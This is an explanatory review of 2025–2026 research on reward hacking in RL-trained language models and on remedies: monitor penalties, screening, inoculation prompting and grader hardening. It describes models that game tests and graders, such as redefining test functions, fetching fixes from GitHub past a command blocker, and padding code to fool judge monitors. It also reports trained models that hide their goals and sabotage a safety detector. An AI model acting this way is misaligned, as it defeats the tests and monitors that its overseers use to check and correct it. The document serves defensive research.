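In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the penalty. They trained a small model on programming problems with a prompt that allowed shortcuts. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a detector's suspicion score (from 0 to 1) multiplied by a penalty weight. The detector based its score on the internal states the model computed while writing code. Some training tasks had incorrect tests that only a shortcut could pass.

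| Penalty weight | Reward for a passing cheat with the maximum suspicion score | Cheats among passing solutions to new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% |

At a weight of 0.5, even a cheat that the detector was certain about received more reward than an honest failure, and the penalty had almost no effect. At a weight of 10, cheating nearly disappeared, and the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 8% to 27%. A strong penalty with an accurate detector can therefore work, even when some training tasks are impossible.

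The same strong penalty failed with a weaker detector, which judged the code by the words it contained. The model changed the wording of its code and kept cheating. By step 240 of training, shortcuts made up 46% of passing solutions, and this detector gave 339 of the model's 344 shortcuts a suspicion score below 0.5. The detector based on internal states, which this training run did not use, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. If a score above 0.5 counts as detection, r had fallen to about 1.5%. With p = 9, a cheat would then earn about 0.85 on average, so the size of the penalty hardly mattered.

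These results come from a model whose prompt included an invitation to cheat. Without that invitation, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. The longest runs lasted 360 steps, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or a stronger model might defeat the better detector too.

Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the detector. Hochberg cites work by Cundy and Gleave in which language models lost reward for responses that a lie detector flagged. With a less accurate detector, the models learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of responses, while a more accurate one made them honest. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a flat penalty for detected cheating preserved honest performance. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) tested penalties with monitors of differing accuracy, alongside other remedies.

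Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of small models trained to write code under penalties from detectors that read their internal states. The models earned reward for passing a visible test and could not see the other tests. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced a model whose pass rate was more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on all the tests together. With the largest penalty, 13 of 90 did. Such a gap does not prove deliberate cheating, but the trend is evidence against the claim that penalties always make the problem worse.

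However, the detector's scores were a poor guide to individual models. Of the 119 runs that ended with a low suspicion score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points. A developer using the training detector to decide which models were safe to release would have accepted all 75.

### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. If monitors only alert engineers and never lower the reward, the reasoning stays informative, because changing it doesn't raise the reward.

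They called the cost of this restraint a "monitorability tax". Part of it is losing the improvement that the penalised model showed early in training. Another part is that a detected cheat keeps its reward, so training keeps reinforcing it until someone patches the exploit. The advice therefore makes fast hardening more important.

Keeping monitors out of the reward still leaves some selection for concealment. Hochberg points out that engineers repair the flaws that monitors reveal, so the exploits that survive are the ones that monitors miss. This pressure is weaker than a penalty's in one respect, because a complete repair removes the exploit's reward whether or not a monitor sees it. A model cannot regain that reward by hiding the same exploit better and would need to find a new one.

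OpenAI adopted a policy against grading a model's reasoning directly, and its misalignment monitors still leave the reward of flagged attempts unchanged. But the policy depends on the training software sending each grader the right text. In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that some training runs had mistakenly exposed models' reasoning to graders. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models that OpenAI had already released. A new automated system found the error.

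OpenAI found no clear decline in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. Accidental exposure may put much less pressure on the reasoning than a penalty aimed at it, like the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less reliable, and has kept its policy.

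## November 2025 to spring 2026: What successful exploits teach a model, and which training remedies help

The harm a rewarded cheat does before someone repairs the environment depends on what the model learns from it. If the model learns only one trick, the repair ends the problem. But in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also hid its goals, cooperated with attackers and sabotaged safety research, although its training rewarded none of these things.

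Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues had discovered it by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. Those models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Betley's models learned by imitating examples the researchers supplied, whereas Anthropic's model learned through RL from its own successful cheats.

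### From cheating on tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues selected programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew a model could exploit. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of a few exploits that make failing code count as passing, either by describing them in the system prompt or by training it on synthetic documents written to resemble the articles and blog posts in ordinary pretraining data. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt both versions of the experiment at AISI with open models, using about 70,000 such documents and three exploits.

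The model then went through RL on the exploitable tasks and learned to cheat. When cheating became frequent, its scores on tests of wider misconduct also rose sharply.

Three of these six tests consisted of questions. One set covered the model's goals, another covered its attitude to AI safety, and the third, from Betley and colleagues, includes an offer to grant the model one wish. The other three tests were scenarios in which an outsider offered to copy the model's weights out of the company, a monitoring system threatened to expose the model, or the model had a chance to frame a human colleague. In a later version of the framing scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI programme if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules, and it can then fabricate the violation.

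When the researchers simply asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding what it wanted. They also used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to give the model a task from the study's own code base, which was to build a tool for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, the model deliberately built a tool that would work badly.

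This last result matters most for developers who use models to harden their own training systems. A model that has learned to cheat may weaken the detector it is asked to write, and the next round of training would then rely on the weakened detector.

### How often the wider misconduct appears

Anthropic's model and environments are private, so other researchers could only approximate the experiment. Golechha and colleagues trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to cheat, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The most misaligned of these runs averaged between 4% and 6.4% over the six tests. One small Olmo model that had read the documents averaged 12.8%, mostly because it framed the colleague in 65% of trials.

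Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

But in another experiment in 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned a wide range of exploits through RL alone, without synthetic documents, and showed almost no misconduct beyond cheating. The documents may partly explain the difference, because they present reward hacking as a single trait, which a model may already associate with bad characters. A model that discovers many separate exploits may learn only a collection of tricks. The models also differ between the experiments, and the training may have been too weak to produce wider misconduct. Rewarding exploits therefore does risk causing wider misconduct, but nobody can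 yet predict from the exploits alone whether a given model will develop it.

### Why ordinary safety training repaired only the chat behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues then put the misaligned model through ordinary safety training using chat-like prompts. The misconduct disappeared on chat-like tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent with tools and files.

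Safety training changes a model only through the episodes it contains. If every episode is a conversation, the model can earn full reward by behaving well in conversations. It never has the chance to sabotage a code base, so sabotage never gets a negative advantage. Good behaviour may still carry over to agentic work, but training does not require it to, and the model can learn to behave differently in the two settings.

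Evidence from Anthropic's later training supports this explanation. When the company trained Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for teaching harmlessness were chats without tools. Anthropic later added tool definitions to these environments and made the system prompts more varied. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, yet agentic misconduct fell substantially. Making the training look more like agentic work was enough to transfer some of the good behaviour to agentic tasks.

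MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that more varied safety training reduced the misconduct. A developer can apply this remedy after the cheating, without knowing which exploits the model used, but someone has to think of the situations the training should include.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a gap can remain after a large amount of such training. They taught GPT-4o to write insecure code and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. On standard questions it gave almost no misaligned answers. When they asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still low, so the safety training had largely worked, but a developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that no misalignment remained.

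### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's most direct remedy was to prevent the model from cheating. If the environment has no working exploit, or an accurate penalty keeps exploits from increasing the reward, the model does not learn to cheat and the wider misconduct does not develop. This requires the developer to find the exploits in time.

Inoculation prompting is for exploits that the developer has missed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) described the method for fine-tuning, where a model imitates given examples. If some examples contain code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs, the developer adds an instruction that asks for such code. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model writes test-specific code much less often than if it had trained on the same examples without the instruction.

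This can work because the instruction makes the model more likely to produce the example before any training, which leaves less pressure to change how it behaves in general. Fine-tuning minimises −ln π, where π is the probability that the model gives to the example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would write the cheating code with probability 0.001 under the ordinary prompt and 0.5 when told to. The loss is then about 6.9 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which draw out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also inoculate better. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, this correlation is noisy, and longer training weakened the protection in some cases.

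In RL, MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation to prevent the wider misconduct rather than the cheating itself, and their model went on cheating in nearly every episode. Their explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with dishonest and malicious characters, so rewarding a cheat that nobody allowed may also strengthen the rest of that character. If the prompt says that exploiting the tests is acceptable, an honest assistant could do the same thing, so the reward does not favour the malicious character.

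A short addition to the system prompt reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny got a similar result with prompts such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated model cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

To test whether the permission has to be in the prompt, Jose and Stastny also trained the model before RL on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses in their environments. The model seemed convinced, since it defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. After RL, however, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had neither documents nor inoculation (0.25 to 0.36). A developer therefore cannot tell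 whether a model is inoculated by asking what it thinks of cheating. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it as intended. The documents contained very little text compared with pretraining, so a much larger set might succeed.

Other attempts at inoculation have gone less well. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a 2026 post by Jose, reports that none of the prompts first tried on a set of realistic reward hacks cleanly reduced misalignment. Golechha and colleagues got inconclusive results because their models misbehaved too rarely for a reduction to stand out. Inoculation can also speed up cheating during training, because it tells the model that exploits are welcome, and it does not protect any real server that the reward depends on.

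### Misalignment behind a trigger

A model that learns to misbehave only when the prompt contains certain words will pass any test that doesn't include them. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and in April 2026 they showed that inoculation can produce it.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". As earlier work had found, the model behaved well once they removed the prompt. But it gave misaligned answers again under other system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". These prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

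A more extreme experiment trained a model on harmless biographical answers that together fit Adolf Hitler, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of responses when a formatting cue from the training data was present. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so under the same cue, as long as there was no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was put back, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Developers therefore can't rely on avoiding the exact inoculation prompt, because even prompts with the opposite meaning can trigger the behavior.

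The same study gives reasons to expect a smaller problem in Anthropic's case. These models imitated text that other models had written. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, and usually reasons before acting. Dubiński and colleagues approximated each condition separately, using models trained to give false answers to trivia questions:

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
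|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers with reasoning | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the misalignment under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt. Reward hacking may be easier to inoculate against than the behaviours in these experiments, since it is less associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. None of the experiments used RL, so they do not show how much conditional misalignment Anthropic's method leaves. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75% to 90% reduction by testing the inoculated model without the training prompt.

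For a coding agent, the likely triggers are ordinary phrases, such as a user's statement that only passing the tests matters, which is close to some inoculation prompts. Several groups have since tried to reduce the number of phrases that act as triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that adding the prompt to only some of the training examples, rather than all of them, led to less unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in all 36 comparisons. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the prompt's text with a learned token that users cannot type. On programming tasks, Qwen and OLMo models then hard-coded the tests far less often than after inoculation with text, but a typed description of the cheat still triggered it in Qwen and Gemma models.

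Using unusual words in an inoculation prompt may not be enough to keep the suppressed behaviour from returning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought the behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted this less well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that adding the word "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" to the prompt raised misalignment in a model inoculated with a special quarantine token. "Sandbox" and "simulation" are common in descriptions of an agent's working environment.

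### Penalties, screening and inoculation on the same task

Wong and colleagues published their controlled comparison, *Steering RL Training*, in December 2025. The version they presented at ICLR 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a second environment that rewarded a medical chatbot for agreeing with patients.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. The grader checked each solution by calling a test function. A deliberate loophole let a submission replace that function by defining its own with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the exploit after roughly 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By step 200, it was cheating in 79% of attempts on new problems,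 and in another 14% it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct.

The researchers compared penalties, inoculation and screening, with three training runs for each version. Screening dropped flagged attempts from the update, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

With a monitor that was always accurate, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. In both cases the model also solved more problems than one trained without any loophole. The remaining cheating under screening came from attempts that both solved the problem and replaced the test function. The monitor did not count these as cheats, so they earned full reward, which continued to reinforce replacing the test function.

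Real monitors make mistakes, and these hurt screening more than penalties. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy on cheats fell to about 50% during training. The judge still caught most cheats but also flagged much honest work, and penalties based on it held cheating down. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. If the monitor screens out most attempts, a few missed cheats can make up most of what remains, especially when correct solutions are rare. In one run, the model's answers grew past 1,000 tokens, where the judge was much less accurate. The judge began to screen out nearly everything, and almost all the attempts that got through were cheats.

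Penalties reduce coding skill more than screening does. GRPO gives a single advantage to a whole attempt, so wrongly penalising a solution makes every part of it less likely, including the good parts. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. With either method, less accurate monitors led to models that were worse at coding.

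Inoculation gave modest and erratic protection against cheating itself. Once the researchers removed the prompt, some runs showed little cheating and others almost as much as runs without inoculation. The prompt that protected best, which described the loophole explicitly, also reduced coding performance the most. These results are consistent with Anthropic's, since Wong and colleagues did not measure wider misconduct and Anthropic was not trying to stop the cheating. *Countdown-Code* found a similar tradeoff in a different model, where inoculation brought cheating below 20% but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

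### When a 90% accurate monitor is good enough

One of the failed penalty runs used a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. An attempt earned 0.5 for code in the right format and another 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it as a cheat. A cheat therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while most honest failures earned 0.5, so once a few cheats had gone undetected, training began to favour cheating over failing honestly.

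Honest work can still earn more than cheating if the model solves enough problems. If q is the share it solves, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, honest work earns an average of 0.5 + 3q − 0.3, or 0.2 + 3q. This exceeds the 0.8 average for cheating when q is above 20%. Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of its training problems at the start, so the two strategies earned nearly the same on average. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have penalized wrongly flagged honest attempts more heavily.

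Using easier tasks is therefore itself a remedy. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setup ten times in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the sequel to the comparison. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with six out of ten on an easier set, where the model solved 49% of the problems at the start of training.

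Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the same idea more directly with two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and a similar loophole. Both models first tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because their own solutions could not pass the tests they wrote. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps, earned little reward, and went back to cheating with tests that checked nothing. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, lower limits made the models return to cheating sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did.

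### Monitors that fail in a pattern

The 2025 comparison had suggested that a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, made an excellent monitor, since no run with a probe-based penalty ended in cheating. In the sequel, however, most of the ten runs that used a simple penalty with either a probe or a language-model judge ended in cheating.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers trained the probes. In 2025 they used examples of the exploit itself, while in 2026 they used other kinds of misconduct, which is closer to the situation of a developer who does not know what the exploit will be. When Wong and colleagues again trained a probe on the exploit itself, it suppressed cheating. But in runs that presented the problems in a new order, the model's internal states still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

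A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The simulated errors were random, so the model could not learn which cheats would escape detection. A real monitor makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and the model learns to exploit it during training. Models trained against a judge added a block of explanation after the code in 29% of their cheats and printed labeled test results in 21%, compared with 5% for each in runs without a monitor. Both additions made the judge more likely to accept a cheat.

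Replacing the judge after training would not have exposed all of this. Accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training, and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against. This weakens Hochberg's proposed test for concealment, which relies on a second monitor kept out of training. The model in these experiments wrote no reasoning, so it was learning to disguise its answers, whereas the model Baker and colleagues studied learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

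Weak penalties did not stop the cheating, and very strong ones could make training degenerate. With double the usual weight and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, the model in 40% of runs came to give only wrong answers while its internal states moved away from what the probe recognised. Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors, more capable judges, easier problems and, for probes, screening instead of penalties. With these changes, judge-based monitors stopped the increase in flattery in the medical environment and almost eliminated invented facts in a biography-writing task. No method in the study removed reward hacking completely without somewhat reducing performance, and all the results come from one small model.

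### Changing the opportunity, the reward or the inference

Closing a loophole removes a way to cheat, while adding easier tasks gives the model more chances to earn the reward honestly. Penalties and screening leave the exploit open but change the reward, so their effect depends on which cheats the monitor misses and how much honest work it flags.

Inoculation changes what a model infers from being rewarded for an exploit, but leaves the exploit and its reward in place. More varied safety training also targets this inference, by teaching the model that good behaviour applies to agentic work too. Neither can be relied on to prevent the next exploit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried to prevent cheating in advance by training gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for cheating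 in coding environments. The model still learned to cheat, even when they kept rewarding it for following the constitution during the same training. Monitors caught a smaller share of its cheats than of those by a model without the constitution.

A developer who discovers a rewarded exploit therefore needs to fix the environment, so that training stops reinforcing the cheat, and to test the model for wider misconduct. The tests need agentic settings that resemble the ones where the model cheated, because any such misconduct is most likely to appear there.

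## February to October 2026: Hardening graders and test environments, by hand and by machine

One repair is rarely enough to fix a training environment, as the Qwen team at Alibaba found while training a coding model on real bugs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks built from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. To hide the real fixes, the team removed the links and labels in each project's version history that led to later versions.

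Later in RL, the models found other ways to get the same answers. They tried to reconnect their copy of the project to GitHub or download its history. The fix was no longer in the sandbox but was still public on the internet. The team wanted to keep network access because agents need it to install software, set up the project and read documentation.

Instead, it added a blocker that checks each command before it runs. If a command contains both a link to a code repository and the name of a network tool, the software refuses to run it and tells the agent that the action is prohibited.

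The team plotted the model's SWE-bench Verified score during training with and without the blocker. With the blocker, the average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130 as the model learned to work through longer problems. Without it, the model learned to retrieve the answers as it became more capable, so a rising score no longer meant it was getting better at fixing bugs.

After reading the model's attempts, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating. But the blocker identifies forbidden commands by their wording, so it covers only the kinds of retrieval the team had thought of.

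*SWE-Master* (2026) used a similar block to intercept attempts to retrieve fixes throughout training, then lifted the restriction on Git, the tool that manages a project's version history. The model's score fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the model had never learned to use such exploits well, so trying them was less productive than solving the problem. If so, hardening during training also gives some protection in unhardened environments, but this was a single comparison and the researchers did not test their explanation.

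### Penalising the shortcuts that remained

By June the Qwen team had added a form of narrow training. *The Verification Horizon* first measures how often another of the team's models, Qwen-Turbo, took shortcuts in environments that the team had already hardened. The model searched the project's history in 21% of attempts, and 57% of those passed, slightly below the average of 60%. Attempts that tampered with the grading software passed 41% of the time. The model retrieved a copy of the solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed.

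Hardening seems to have removed most of the benefit of the first two shortcuts but not of the third. The comparison is rough because models cheat more on hard tasks, so attempts that include cheating pass less often even where the cheat sometimes works.

The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including its commands, network connections and edited files, and compares it with a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model examines recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list. Averaged over three sets of bug-fixing tasks, the results were:

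| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With monitoring, the total pass rate fell by almost 8 percentage points, while the rate of apparently honest passes rose by 20 points. Judged by the tests alone, the unmonitored model would have ranked higher. Late in that model's training, its honest performance dropped sharply even though it kept passing the tests.

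The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, which is the main weakness of this result. Any cheat missing from the list counted as honest work, and models in controlled experiments have learned to find such gaps when penalized. Regular updates to the list make this less likely, but the team did not report a check with an independent monitor.

The team also used a model to find faulty tasks by exploring each environment and judging whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved. Removing tasks that failed this check improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third. Removing them should also reduce the number of impossible tasks.

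### Putting the grader out of reach

The basic measures protect the grader without anyone having to recognise a particular cheat. Running the grader in a separate, isolated container keeps the agent from editing it, provided that the container receives only the finished work. Read-only tests keep the agent from changing the checks, and testing on data it never sees makes it harder to tailor code to particular inputs. A fresh workspace for each episode prevents leftover files from affecting the next one. File-access logs record what the agent opened or changed, which helps reveal whether it stole answers.

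A grader also needs a safe response when something goes wrong. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues give a score of zero if the program does not build, fewer tests run than expected, or grading takes too long. Otherwise an agent could pass by preventing the tests from running.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of two protections. Its agents edited code to improve a small machine-learning model, with the evaluation script and the test data in the same workspace. The first protection computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the workspace, and the second blocked the training code from reading the test data.

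In the first test, a scripted attacker tried both to change the script and to steal the test data. With no protection, both attacks succeeded in every episode. The clean script alone stopped only the tampering, the block on test data alone stopped only the theft, and using them together stopped both.

When agents chose their own edits, they tried to change the evaluation in about half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data. The clean script reduced successful tampering to zero. The attempt rate is weak evidence about current frontier models, because the experiment used TinyLlama and a Qwen chat model. The rate was also the same for both models, so it may reflect the design of the two agents more than any tendency of the models.

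In a broader test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The unprotected version left grading scripts and information about the answers accessible to the models, as many public benchmarks do.

| Protection | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
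| Randomised file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If each measure had independently removed its own share of the exploits, about 1.3% of attempts would still have contained one. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the measures complement each other.

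However, models cheat more when an honest solution takes longer. On harder versions of the tasks that kept the same weaknesses, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from zero to 1.2%. Claude's increase is too small to be reliable alone, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks. A grader that looks safe on easy tasks may face many more attacks when a developer moves to harder ones.

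A developer who knows which folder holds the answers can remove it, which is more reliable than warning the model not to use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the solution and the tests for 89 command-line tasks in a folder that the agent could open, with a note explaining what the folder contained. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning not to exploit weaknesses reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% when told not to read that folder.

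Careful grading can withstand many attempts to cheat. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take hours, agents tried to cheat on 15 of 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned a reward. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so agents had a strong incentive to try them.

Inspecting only the starting files and the final answer would miss many cases of reward hacking. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded attempts, often after the agent had done legitimate work. Ordinary records almost never showed whether an exploit had affected the score, so developers also need logs from inside the run. Separate containers don't fully protect graders either, because some graders execute code hidden in a submission when they open it.

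### One model attacks and another repairs

All these protections depend on someone knowing what to protect, but large training sets contain too many tasks for people to examine one by one. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders. The models found working exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. Many tasks had several separate weaknesses, so repairing one left the others open.

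Their remedy, published in June, uses models to both attack and repair graders. A "hacker" gets up to three tries to pass a task without doing it. If it succeeds, a "fixer" reads the record of the attack and changes the grader to reject it. A "solver" then tries to do the task honestly. If the solver passes, the new grader replaces the old one and the hacker attacks again. If the solver fails, the software discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong. The process ends when the hacker finds no more ways to cheat or the budget runs out.

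The hacker is also allowed to read the grader's source code, so it can target particular checks instead of guessing. The fixers share repairs to common grading software, so a flaw that affects many tasks does not have to be found separately in each one.

Zhong and colleagues tested the loop on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, and on Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks. The small model Gemini 3 Flash acted as hacker and fixer. Stronger models then attacked the results without seeing the graders or receiving any hints:

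| Tasks | Attacker | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

### Why KernelBench was easier to harden

The KernelBench tasks in the experiment share one grader, which checks that a program's output is correct and measures how long it takes to run, so a repair found on any task protects all of them. The hackers and fixers worked on up to 100 tasks at once. The final grader for the first task included repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. Because the tasks share a grader, the researchers measured attack success on the first task only.

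Terminal Bench has no such common core, because each task has its own tests. One task may ask for a working display server and another for a corrected statistical program. The fixers could share repairs to the surrounding software but not to the checks that determine whether the work is done. The loop also did worse there against publicly described exploits. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received those descriptions, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%, compared with 62% to zero on KernelBench.

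Some tasks leave nothing for a grader to check. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Improving the test won't help, so the developer has to change the infrastructure or drop the task.

On KernelBench, the final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution by Gemini and Opus. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver for this benchmark with a stored reference solution, which did not use a standard programming tool that most honest solutions need. When the fixers blocked that tool along with the exploits, the reference solution still passed. The researchers then had the fixer relax the two repairs responsible, which raised honest success to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus while attack success stayed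 at zero.

At an earlier stage, the same relaxation had raised Gemini's unhinted attack success from zero back to 61%. The grader had been stopping attacks largely by rejecting nearly everything. It could not accept honest solutions and still block attacks until the eighth round. An attack success rate therefore means little without the honest pass rate.

### A stronger version of the loop

In October, a partly overlapping team addressed this problem in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They first moved each grader into its own sandbox. Their software runs a reference solution, records which files the solution changes and lists the files to pass to the grader. The fixer can later shorten or extend this list and edit the tests.

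Every repair must then pass three checks. A reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter what the task requires. The software replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a new solver attempts the task without seeing the grader or any earlier solution.

The last check catches mistakes that replay misses. On a task that asked for an image classifier, the fixer shortened the list of files passed to the grader, and all 11 stored solutions still worked. A new solver then wrote a correct program that depended on a file missing from the list. The software rejected the repair, and the fixer restored the file to the list while keeping its new protection against cheating.

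The smaller models GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra did the hardening, and three stronger models tested the results. Besides Terminal Bench and KernelBench, the tests included SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. Each cell gives the success rate per attempt before and after hardening:

| Tasks | Model | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
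|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% → 8% | 82% → 49% | 91% → 93% |
| Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 70% → 12% | 99% → 63% | 93% → 91% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% → 8% | 83% → 40% | 81% → 79% |
| SETA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% → 20% | 81% → 66% | 94% → 90% |
| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 90% → 35% | 99% → 74% | 95% → 90% |
| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% → 28% | 93% → 72% | 93% → 85% |
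| KernelBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% → 0% | 96% → 63% | 96% → 97% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 93% → 0% | 98% → 81% | 99% → 98% |
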